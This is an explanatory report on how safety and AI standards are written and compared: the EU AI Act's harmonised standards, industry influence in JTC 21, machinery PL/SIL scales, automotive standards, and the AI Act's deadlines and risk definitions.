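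The decision is dated 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. Anjinho found no maladministration, but she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to get more transparency from the standards bodies and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), opened with that request. There was no sign of a public reply from the Commission in the following week.

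The outcome clears the Commission's conduct, but whether companies dominate JTC 21 was not really a question for the Ombudsman, because her office supervises EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her suggestions are also not binding.

### Should industry have the central role?

The Commission defends industry's role in writing standards mostly on practical grounds. Turning a legal requirement into a specification takes people who know how the systems work, and most of them work for companies that build them. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such rules would keep every company that makes AI systems out of JTC 21.

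The history of integrity levels supports part of this argument. People outside the industry could hardly have known the practical limit for British railway equipment, for instance. A committee without manufacturers could easily set a level that no product meets. Companies would then ignore the level or find an assessor who didn't check carefully.

The case against industry influence is strongest where the question is not really technical. Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue that the standards process suits standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety protection. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they think it serves fundamental rights badly because well-resourced companies can shape the text to suit their commercial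 interests and weaken protection for the people affected. An engineer at an AI company may know how to measure whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority on how large a difference is acceptable.

Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. He added that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. The Commission has resisted on at least one point, ruling that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not be used to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. One reason was that "risk" in that standard means risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights.

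Yeung and Shaw propose that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI keep writing standards for compatibility and basic safety. Where a standard affects many groups with conflicting interests, or is politically contested, the Commission would instead preside over the drafting of "common specifications", with more public participation. The AI Act already allows such specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning any.

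Their proposal would move the lobbying as much as reduce it. Corporate Europe Observatory itself complains that companies lobbied heavily over the AI Act, which EU institutions wrote, and got a much weaker text. Outsiders could see more of who asked for what on the second track, because requests for access to documents work better against a public body. The first track would offer much of the same benefit if experts had to name their employers and consultants their clients. The need for industry's knowledge is a good reason to include its engineers, but a poor reason to keep secret who pays them.

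### Tracing a change

Counting seats shows who could have influenced a standard. To find out who did, an investigator has to pick a particular requirement and follow it through the drafts:

1. Compare the earliest draft that contains the requirement with the published text, and note each change.
2. Find the comments that asked for the change and who sent them. Identical wording from several countries suggests a single author.
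3. Check how the national bodies voted, and whether any made its support conditional on the change.
4. Work out who saves money because of the change and who carries any extra risk.
5. Look for other explanations, such as a regulator who made the same request or a trial that showed the old text to be unworkable.
6. Look for what industry asked for and did not get.

Suppose a draft standard with four levels requires an outside assessor for levels 3 and 4, the top two, but the published version requires one only for level 4. Six national bodies had asked for the change, four of them in the same words. Manufacturers of level 3 products save the assessor's fee, and their customers lose an independent check. This would be good evidence of industry influence. The evidence would be much weaker if regulators had also asked for the change because there were too few qualified assessors.

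Anyone who collects only the changes that companies wanted and got will find that companies always win. That approach leaves out defeats such as Rule 11 on medical software, which became law despite manufacturers' complaints. Even a count of both wins and losses would miss partial victories, such as the extra time that makers of artificial joints got.

Who bears the cost of a standard is also only a clue to who shaped it. The one-step reduction for motorcycles saves their makers money, but that alone does not show that they asked for it. The EU's final railway targets of 2015 were less demanding for suppliers than the draft, yet a supplier's expert had used a stricter figure for single deaths.

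The method starts with the first draft, so it misses influence on the draft itself. If a company's policy became that draft and nobody objected, there is no change to trace. An investigator would have to compare the draft with earlier documents from companies and international committees, and ask which options never appeared.

Outsiders can compare a JTC 21 enquiry draft with the final standard to see some of the changes, but they cannot see the working drafts or who was behind each comment. A published table of comments listing each commenter's employer or client would reveal more about industry's influence than another count of the committee's members.

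## Dealing with standards that overlap

A single product often has to follow several standards, each with its own committee. Two standards may grade the same function on different scales, and there may be hazards that no standard covers. Committees may also use the same word or letter for different things, which misleads anyone who moves a component from one industry to another.

### One guard door, two levels

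Machine builders can choose between two standards for the controls that protect workers. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PLs), from a up to e, and IEC 62061 has SILs 1 to 3. Both have long been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive, so a builder who follows either one correctly gets the presumption of conformity.

*Safety of Machinery* (Chinniah, Nix and colleagues, 2019) traces ISO 13849 to EN 954-1, a 1996 European standard that sorted control circuits into five categories, mainly by how they behave when a part fails. The five performance levels in ISO 13849 originally corresponded to these categories, and the drafters did not try to match them to IEC 61508. IEC 62061 followed in 2005 as the machinery version of IEC 61508.

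What the two scales share is a measure, dangerous failures per hour. ISO (2010) published a conversion table in a technical report that experts from both committees wrote:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The table converts the reliability of a finished circuit. It does not ensure that the two standards demand the same reliability to begin with.

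*Global trends in the safety of machinery*, from Phoenix Contact, describes a door that guards a fast spindle. Opening the door has to stop the spindle within 800 milliseconds, and this happens about six times an hour. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 has two options each for how serious the injury is, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. If the spindle could cut off a finger and moves too fast for anyone to pull back, the injury is serious, exposure is frequent, and people can hardly avoid the harm. The result is PL e, which converts to SIL 3.

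The 2005 edition of IEC 62061 has four grades of severity. Losing a finger is grade 3, while grade 4 covers death or the loss of an eye or an arm. The team then adds scores for how often people are exposed (5), how likely the dangerous event is (3, for "possible") and how hard it is to avoid (5, for "impossible"):

5 + 3 + 5 = 13

At severity 3, a total of 11 to 13 gives SIL 2, one level lower than the ISO result. If the spindle could sever an arm, the requirement would be SIL 3 and the two standards would give the same result.

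The difference arises because ISO's graph puts a lost finger and a death in the same severity class. Chinniah and colleagues also criticise the graph for being too sensitive to the severity rating, since changing the injury from serious to slight usually lowers the result by two levels. The 2015 edition partly remedies this: a team may choose a lower level if it can justify a low probability for the dangerous event. For this door, that would make the two standards agree.

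The choice of standard affects the hardware. According to ISO, a door interlock at PL e or SIL 3 must keep working after one fault, for instance by using two mechanical position switches, because designers cannot normally rule out a broken switch actuator. At SIL 2, a single channel may be enough. A builder who wants to use only one switch therefore has a reason to try both standards before choosing one.

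Some of the disagreement comes from the assessors. Chinniah and colleagues cite a test in which 19 assessors rated 16 cases involving mobile machines and industrial robots, and their final PLs and SILs differed.

### The merger that ran out of time

The 2010 technical report announced that ISO and IEC intended to merge the two standards through a joint working group. It found that either method, correctly applied, could achieve a comparable reduction in risk. It also sought feedback from users before the merger, and Control Global's *Machinery Safety Standards Survey* describes a questionnaire about the difficulties people had with the existing texts. The merged standard, ISO/IEC 17305, was due in 2017.

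The unified standard, IEC/ISO 17305, was never published. Jones's *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years* says the project ended after ISO's machinery committee met in October 2015, because the committee could not reconcile the differences by its deadline. Rockwell Automation's *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled* also attributes the cancellation to a lack of time. Jones led the IEC 62061 group and worked for Rockwell, which makes industrial controls, so both accounts come from the same company. Neither reports a vote or identifies the decisive differences. The joint working group disbanded in 2018.

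The arguments for each standard are easier to find than the arguments made at the meeting. Chinniah and colleagues say the IEC method handles complex electronics better and gives designers more freedom to divide a system into parts. ISO's method needs simpler calculations, keeps the familiar categories and covers hydraulic and pneumatic controls. They cite figures showing that 90 per cent of machine builders and users work with ISO 13849-1 and 30 per cent with IEC 62061, so some evidently use both. A merged standard that resembled IEC's would have put most of the burden of switching on the majority who used ISO's.

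Some of that majority already thought ISO 13849 contained too much probability theory. In *German machine tools are the safest in the world*, a 2014 press release from the machine tool builders' association VDW, Dominic Deutges complained that hydraulic clamping circuits with a good record on thousands of machines failed the new calculations. The calculations for a simple lathe ran to about 200 pages, plus 80 for the risk assessment. Eberhard Beck of the lathe maker Index said that large electrical companies were driving the standards as vendors, and that smaller machine builders had little or no influence. Neither man was objecting to the merger, but they were unlikely to have welcomed a text closer to IEC 61508.

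Their complaint about the calculations had some merit. Chinniah and colleagues report early signs that ISO's figures for hydraulic and pneumatic valves are too pessimistic, though the samples were small. The 2015 edition gave better typical figures for hydraulic parts that rarely operate. But a good record on German lathes doesn't show that control circuits in general were safe enough. In a Polish study of 144 machine accidents between 1996 and 2002, malfunctioning control systems caused 54 of them.

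The standards have since grown more alike without merging. According to Panel Builder US's *Pilz* (2023), both revisions drew on discussions held during the failed merger, and each standard now accepts subsystems built under the other. Phoenix Contact's *EN IEC 62061 updated* adds that IEC 62061 now also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems, and that nobody is still pursuing the original merger. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is the latest version of IEC 62061 and includes amendments from 2024 and 2026.

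### A crash without a malfunction

The Machinery Directive also covers equipment such as gas turbines, whose emergency functions may act less than once a year. Phoenix Contact points out that neither of the two overlapping machinery standards dealt with such functions, although some manufacturers had wrongly relied on the standards for the presumption of conformity. An amendment to IEC 62061 was meant to fill this gap with limits from IEC 61508.

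The car industry's standards had a larger gap. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour under Autopilot's control hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2017 that Autopilot was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. The system did not brake or give a warning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had already closed its own investigation without identifying a defect.

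The system was not designed to stop for crossing traffic, so the car's failure to stop was not a malfunction and ISO 26262 did not apply to it. A higher ASIL would have required more reviews and better protection against faults, but a car built perfectly to that design would still have hit the lorry.

ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. ISO published it as a preliminary specification for driver assistance in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It deals with limits in sensors, algorithms and specifications, and with misuse that a carmaker can foresee. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known hazards, and test it widely to find unknown ones.

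The standard uses severity and controllability to decide which hazards need this work, but it assigns no ASILs. This is probably because an ASIL determines which methods are used to avoid and control faults, and adding more of those methods does not extend a sensor's range. Instead, the carmaker sets a criterion for acceptable risk and derives a testing target from it. The standard's examples of such criteria include the British, French and German principles used on the railways.

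Suppose a carmaker accepts at most one harmful false emergency stop per 10 million kilometres. It would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without such a stop to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit, according to the formula for failure-free testing. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h would have to drive day and night for 250 days to cover that distance.

This approach fits the problem better than an ASIL, but it makes companies harder to compare because two carmakers can follow the standard with different criteria. It might have helped at Williston. ISO 21448 would have required Tesla to analyse both the known scenario of a lorry crossing the road and the foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, though Tesla would still have chosen the criterion. The system had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot. The NTSB recommended that carmakers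 restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

### Attackers and trained software

Deliberate attacks needed a separate scale because attackers choose when to strike. A fault that matters only on icy mountain roads gets a low exposure rating, but an attacker can wait until the car is on such a road.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, therefore leaves out exposure. A team rates the damage an attack could do to safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy, and then rates how feasible the attack is. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5. An annex adds, as guidance only, four cybersecurity assurance levels that set how rigorous the security work should be.

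A component's security risk can differ sharply from its ASIL. A brake controller at ASIL D may have a low security risk if an attacker would have to dismantle the car to reach it. A unit that stores the owner's movements may need no ASIL but have a high security risk if anyone can reach it over the internet. Attack feasibility can also change overnight when somebody publishes a method of attack, while the ASIL stays the same.

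Safety and security standards can conflict over updates. The railway software standard EN 50716, *Railway applications*, notes that a security threat may call for a fast update, while safety-related software needs thorough testing and approval before any update. It advises a balance but does not specify which should take priority. The case for testing first is strong, because Volvo's brake recall followed an over-the-air update meant to fix a camera.

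A neural network can make mistakes even when its code is correct. It may, for example, overlook a lorry seen from the side because its training images showed too few lorries from that angle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems. It covers choosing and checking training data, analysing errors, monitoring the system after release and making a structured argument that it is safe. It adds no scale of its own, so a function keeps the ASIL it would have had without AI. As a publicly available specification, it has less standing than a full standard.

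Machinery has no equivalent in its main standard. *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from the German accident insurers (DGUV), notes that the standard's new edition has no specific requirements for AI software. This gap matters more now that the EU has taken machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime.

### Five meanings of C

PL c is the middle level for machinery, ASIL C is the second highest for cars, and class C is the highest for medical software. In the ASIL table, C3 means that a driver can hardly control the situation, and a "type-C standard" is a machinery standard for one kind of product. Nobody is likely to confuse all five, but buyers do compare the top grades of different scales:

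| | ASIL D | SIL 3 | IEC 62304 class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines it | Severity, exposure and controllability | The reduction in risk that the function must provide | Severity, if the risk is unacceptable after outside safeguards |
| Highest on its scale | Yes | In machinery, but not in IEC 61508 | Yes |
| Random hardware failures | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand | No figure, as it covers only software |

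Engineers often treat ASIL D as roughly equal to SIL 3, although its target failure rate alone would make it SIL 4. Class C, which applies to medical device software, has no target failure rate, so it cannot be placed on either scale.

A certificate can mislead even when the name of the level stays the same. Take a shut-off valve certified to SIL 3 for a chemical plant that needs it less than once a year. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0005, and the plant tests it annually. That probability is roughly half the hourly failure rate multiplied by the hours between tests, so the failure rate is:

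2 × 0.0005 ÷ 8,760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

On a machine that needs the valve six times an hour, the level depends on the valve's hourly rate of dangerous failure, which falls in SIL 2, or PL d. The real rate may be higher, because a valve that used to move a few times a year now moves 24,000 times in 4,000 working hours and wears faster.

An ASIL D controller could also cause trouble in a factory because it was certified on the assumption that it would be switched off at night. Cars commonly check for hidden faults each time they start. Suppose a backup circuit develops a hidden fault at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If it is checked before every one-hour trip, the average chance that the backup has already failed is one in two million. If the same controller runs in a machine for a year without restarting, the average chance is about one in 230.

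Data sheets often give machine builders a component's mean time to dangerous failure when they need a failure rate per hour. ISO warns that one is the inverse of the other only for a single channel without diagnostics.

### Converting, ranking or merging

A mapping table is the least disruptive remedy, since every company can keep its own standard. But the PL and SIL table covers only failure rates, and both standards also have requirements against systematic failures. ISO therefore forbids designers from mixing requirements from the two standards within one subsystem. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 adds conditions for using parts with a SIL, which make the conversion safer but give designers more to check. According to DGUV, a subsystem developed under the IEC standards must be intended for frequent or continuous use, which excludes the shut-off valve. Its designers must also have used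 IEC 61508's usual route for deciding how much redundancy it needs, rather than the alternative based on field data.

Committees can also state which standard takes precedence. In machinery, the standard for a particular product comes first, and designers use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 only if the product standard sets no level. If a product standard set the level for the spindle door, experts on that type of machine would already have chosen between PL e and SIL 2 for every designer. Beck wanted product standards to take precedence because the people who write them know the accident record. The drawback is that each product needs its own committee.

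Committees can also publish guidance on how two standards fit together, but this adds another document. ISO withdrew the technical report with the PL and SIL table after ten years, once both standards had absorbed its contents. DIN's *Safety of machinery* describes a newer specification, IEC/TS 63394, that helps users apply either standard without replacing them.

A merger succeeded in railway software, where EN 50128, for signalling, and EN 50657, for software on trains, became EN 50716. The conditions were much better than in machinery because both standards came from CENELEC's railway committee and used the same SILs, so nobody had to give up a scale.

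*Railway applications* is also written to limit disruption for existing users. It leaves some clauses and three tables blank so that the old numbering still works, and it keeps the options for organising a project broadly unchanged. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. The new text applies in full to existing systems only after major modifications, so companies with old software still need people who know the old rules.

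This caution also preserved an old weakness. EN 50716 has five levels, from basic integrity to SIL 4, but in practice only three sets of techniques, because SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. The merger was an opportunity to separate the levels or reduce their number, but the foreword's list of significant changes mentions neither.

A merged standard also needs updating, and a 2026 draft amendment to *Railway applications* responds to misunderstandings about AI. It would explain that the table of techniques that includes AI is mainly for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of AI in areas that don't affect safety. The working group decided not to loosen the requirements, because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway systems are still at an early stage.

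## Writing harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk tier

The EU's legislature wrote the risk tiers into the AI Act, so JTC 21, unlike the committees behind SILs and ASILs, has no levels to set and instead writes the technical detail for the high-risk tier. The Act bans a few practices, puts most of its requirements on high-risk AI systems, requires disclosure from some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely alone. General-purpose models have separate rules. Legislators also widened the ban by law, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

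The high-risk tier has no grades. The same articles on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy apply to a program that filters job applications and to one that helps diagnose cancer. Any difference in rigour has to come from how each provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) judges the risks. The risk management standard therefore has to determine much of what the choice of SIL determines in IEC 61508, which is how much rigour a system needs.

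### One hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants by how well they would probably do the job. Article 6 of the AI Act contains two routes into the high-risk tier, and the company would reason as follows:

1. One route is for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The hiring tool is not part of such a product.
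2. The other route is for the uses listed in Annex III. These include analysing job applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
3. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and only does one of four limited kinds of task.
4. No exemption is available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automatically processing their personal data. Ranking applicants by expected performance is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

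A more modest tool could escape the tier:

| What the tool does | Exemption the company could claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications by vacancy | Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
| Improves the wording of an assessment that a recruiter has written | Improves the result of finished human work | Exempt |
| Flags decisions that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern, for a person to review | Detects patterns without replacing human judgement | Exempt, unless it profiles the recruiter |
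| Translates applications | Preparatory task | Exempt |
| Ranks applicants by expected performance | None | High-risk |

The company makes this assessment itself. To claim an exemption, it must document its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to any authority that asks. The 2026 law simplified registration but kept it mandatory.

Some cases are less clear than the table suggests. The company could describe its product as a tool that summarises applications for recruiters, which sounds like a preparatory task. But a recruiter with 500 summaries to read will rarely open the originals, and so will usually miss whatever the program leaves out. As with the mole app, the classification depends a lot on how the maker words the intended purpose.

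Even a high-risk hiring tool does not need an outside assessor before sale. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve these assessors, known as notified bodies. The company classifies its own tool, checks it and declares that it conforms. Because nobody else checks the tool before it reaches the market, the text the company checks it against matters a great deal.

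### Missed deadlines

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. It kept the same ten subjects but aligned the requirements with the final Act.

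The new request sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, but JTC 21's own timeline, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the request remains valid until 28 February 2027. The committee missed both dates, and by the end of August 2026 it had published only one of the standards.

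The committee told the Council that the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. This inexperience is partly a result of openness, because a committee that recruits beyond the usual companies will get more beginners.

The drafts also had basic problems. The Commission's review of February 2025 criticised their level of detail, structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The officials used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company or its staff. The last criterion is awkward for a standard on quality management, which is about how a company works. With such problems two months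 before the original deadline, the standards were unlikely to be ready on time.

### Skipping the formal vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If a draft passed the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry could be addressed only in the next version.

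CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary. Much of it defends them as inclusive, but it names no critics and describes no objections. There is no public record of the boards' discussion either, so the arguments against the measures have to be inferred from the measures themselves.

A small drafting group has more influence over the wording because it writes the text, and a charity's part-time expert is less likely to be in it than a member of a large company's standards team. Postponing comments is a bigger problem, because a country that votes for a draft but wants changes will not get them in the first edition. A country with serious concerns therefore has a reason to vote against. Skipping the formal vote, which takes only eight weeks plus preparation, saves little time compared with the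 years already lost.

The best argument for the measures is that late standards hurt small companies most. Small companies need the standard to work out what the Act requires, while large ones can pay lawyers and engineers to do it.

The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go through an enquiry after the decision. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed on both thresholds, the share of countries in favour and the share of population they represent, and drew 1,288 comments. ETUC does not say which countries voted against it or why, so it is unclear whether any did so because of the fast track.

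The enquiry was a real check, since national bodies rejected a draft that everyone was in a hurry to publish. The experts planned a five-day meeting in London in March to go through disputed comments. The fast track let CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote only after a successful enquiry, so the revised draft presumably went to a vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026.

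### One standard in force

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 in July as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, and it took legal effect that day.

The presumption of conformity is less certain for quality management. The Commission's request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but quality management is in Article 17. This may be why adamleonsmith wrote that a citation would "hopefully" give the presumption for Article 17. In practice, an authority would find it hard to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose.

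The other standards are further behind. (The prefix "pr" marks a draft.)

| Standard | Subject | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias, and quality of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
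| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Enquiry due to end on 10 February 2026 |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is the source for the cybersecurity draft and ETUC for those last reported in February, some of which have probably moved on since.

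The risk management draft matters most for the hiring tool. Sweden's national body collected comments on it from 11 May to 1 July (SIS, *prEN 18228*, 2026), and Germany's did so from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). No result had appeared by early December. The draft also relies on another unfinished draft, prEN 18229-1, parts of which it makes compulsory. The Commission had told the committee to avoid chains in which one standard relies on another that relies on a third.

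### New dates for the high-risk rules

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had almost no harmonised standards to follow. In late 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The legislature set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

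Fixed dates were the better choice. If the obligations had applied only once the standards were ready, every delay in the committee would have postponed them for the companies whose employees sit on it. That would have been a bad incentive even if nobody stalled on purpose. The drawback of fixed dates is that the rules may again take effect before the standards are ready.

Sources give different adoption dates for the amending law because it went through several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The date to cite is 8 July, the one given for the regulation in the Official Journal. The Journal published the text on 24 July, and the law came into force three days later.

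We can estimate whether the risk management standard will be ready in time by assuming that it moves as fast as EN 18286 did:

- From the end of the enquiry to adoption: about five and a half months
- From adoption to citation in the Official Journal: about three months

An estimate that counts from the end of the German comment period puts the adoption of prEN 18228 in late April 2027 and its citation around the end of July. The maker of the hiring tool would then have four months to apply the standard. The estimate allows for the draft failing its enquiry, as the first draft did. The standard could be ready sooner if the draft passes and skips the formal vote. The Commission may have to extend its request, which expires before April.

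A company worried about the deadline could launch early. If it lawfully sells at least one unit of a type and model before the new rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years. Software makers usually want to update their products, which limits the exemption's value, but someone will have to decide which updates are significant.

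### Machinery leaves, medical devices stay

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the EU has to write similar requirements into each product's own law.

The 2026 law moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a robot maker will find its AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This spares manufacturers from working with two overlapping laws, but it also creates a second set of requirements that could diverge from the AI Act's, especially since the main machinery standard, ISO 13849-1, has no requirements for AI software.

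JTC 21 will still influence machinery for a while. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act where they cover the same requirements. If the machinery committees are slow, a general standard written partly for hiring and exam software could become the usual way to show that a robot's AI is safe.

Medical devices remain in Section A. AI in a device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, so from August 2028 the mole app will have to meet the AI Act as well as the device rules. The 2026 law requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act requirements can be limited because device law or another Section A law already protects people at least as well. Device makers can also add the Act's quality management requirements to the system they already run.

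Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for devices start to apply. To continue, a body must be designated under the AI Act before the period ends. If too few bodies are designated in time, device makers could face a shortage of assessors.

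The law also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude AI that only provides convenience or better performance. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people, so calling a feature a convenience does not always exclude it. Legislators thereby adjusted the boundary of the high-risk tier without renaming it or involving a standards committee.

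### Risk to whom?

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, available since December 2023, but the Commission ruled it out because the standard's objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The difference matters for the hiring tool. Suppose it wrongly rejects 400 qualified applicants a year. Few find out why, so only two sue, at a cost to the company of €50,000 each. Preventing the errors would cost €300,000 a year.

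The errors cost the company €100,000 a year, which is less than it would spend to prevent them. Under the Act, the risk is that they deprive 400 people of a fair chance at a job, whether or not those people sue. A company could manage the risks to itself very well and barely notice this one.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI affects individuals and society, and many of its procedures would be useful to a company that has to follow EN 18286. But the Commission was right to want a separate standard, because a presumption of conformity for ISO/IEC 42001 would have let a company claim that it met the Act because it had a management system built around its own objectives.

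The Commission's request allows international standards where their definitions and aims are compatible with the Act, and the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may end up supporting part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC have also been considering ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, though not as a harmonised one. A buyer could easily mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

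### Acceptable to the provider

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the Act's definition of risk and excludes risks to organisations. It requires providers to identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first for each risk and then for all of them together.

The provider also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, based on a policy set by its management. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two annexes give guidance, one on fundamental rights and the other on the evidence behind the criteria, but both are informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

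The committee borrowed this approach from medical devices. The sentence about acceptable levels is almost identical to one in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, which the draft also cites for one of its definitions. The approach has a long and respectable record in medicine, but two things that support it there are missing in hiring. A patient usually gets the benefit of a device as well as the risk, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other. With a hiring tool, the employer gets most of the benefit and the applicants bear the risk. A notified body also examines the riskier devices before sale, while no outside body has to examine a hiring tool.

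### Should the standard set numbers?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. Who should choose those thresholds is an open question. JTC 21's debates on this are confidential, but most of the arguments are probably similar to those made about other scales.

The first argument for putting numbers in the standard concerns the burden of proof. Two companies could follow prEN 18228 correctly with criteria that differ by a factor of ten, and once the standard is cited, both would benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought one company's criteria too lax would have no agreed figure to compare them with. Carmakers share a table for finding an ASIL, yet the experts in the pod workshop still disagreed. The Commission's request also calls for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable,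 but a criterion that each company writes for itself is objective only in that others can check whether the company met it.

The first difficulty with numbers is choosing what to measure. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and that 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A perfect program shortlists exactly those 500 people:

| Possible limit | Result for the perfect program |
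|---|---|
| Wrongly reject no more than 5% of the qualified applicants of either sex | Passes, with 0% for both |
| Shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men | Fails, with 67% (20% ÷ 30%) |

Choosing between these limits means choosing an idea of fairness. The second limit resembles the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a larger gap as a sign of possible discrimination. The limit is useful as a warning, because the gap might reflect a biased idea of who is qualified, but as a pass mark it would reject a program that made no mistakes.

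A single figure would also have to cover uses as different as exams, credit and border control. Railway engineers could start from decades of accident statistics, but most uses of AI have no comparable data. A company that has reached a published limit also has little reason to improve further, as with the EU's fixed railway targets.

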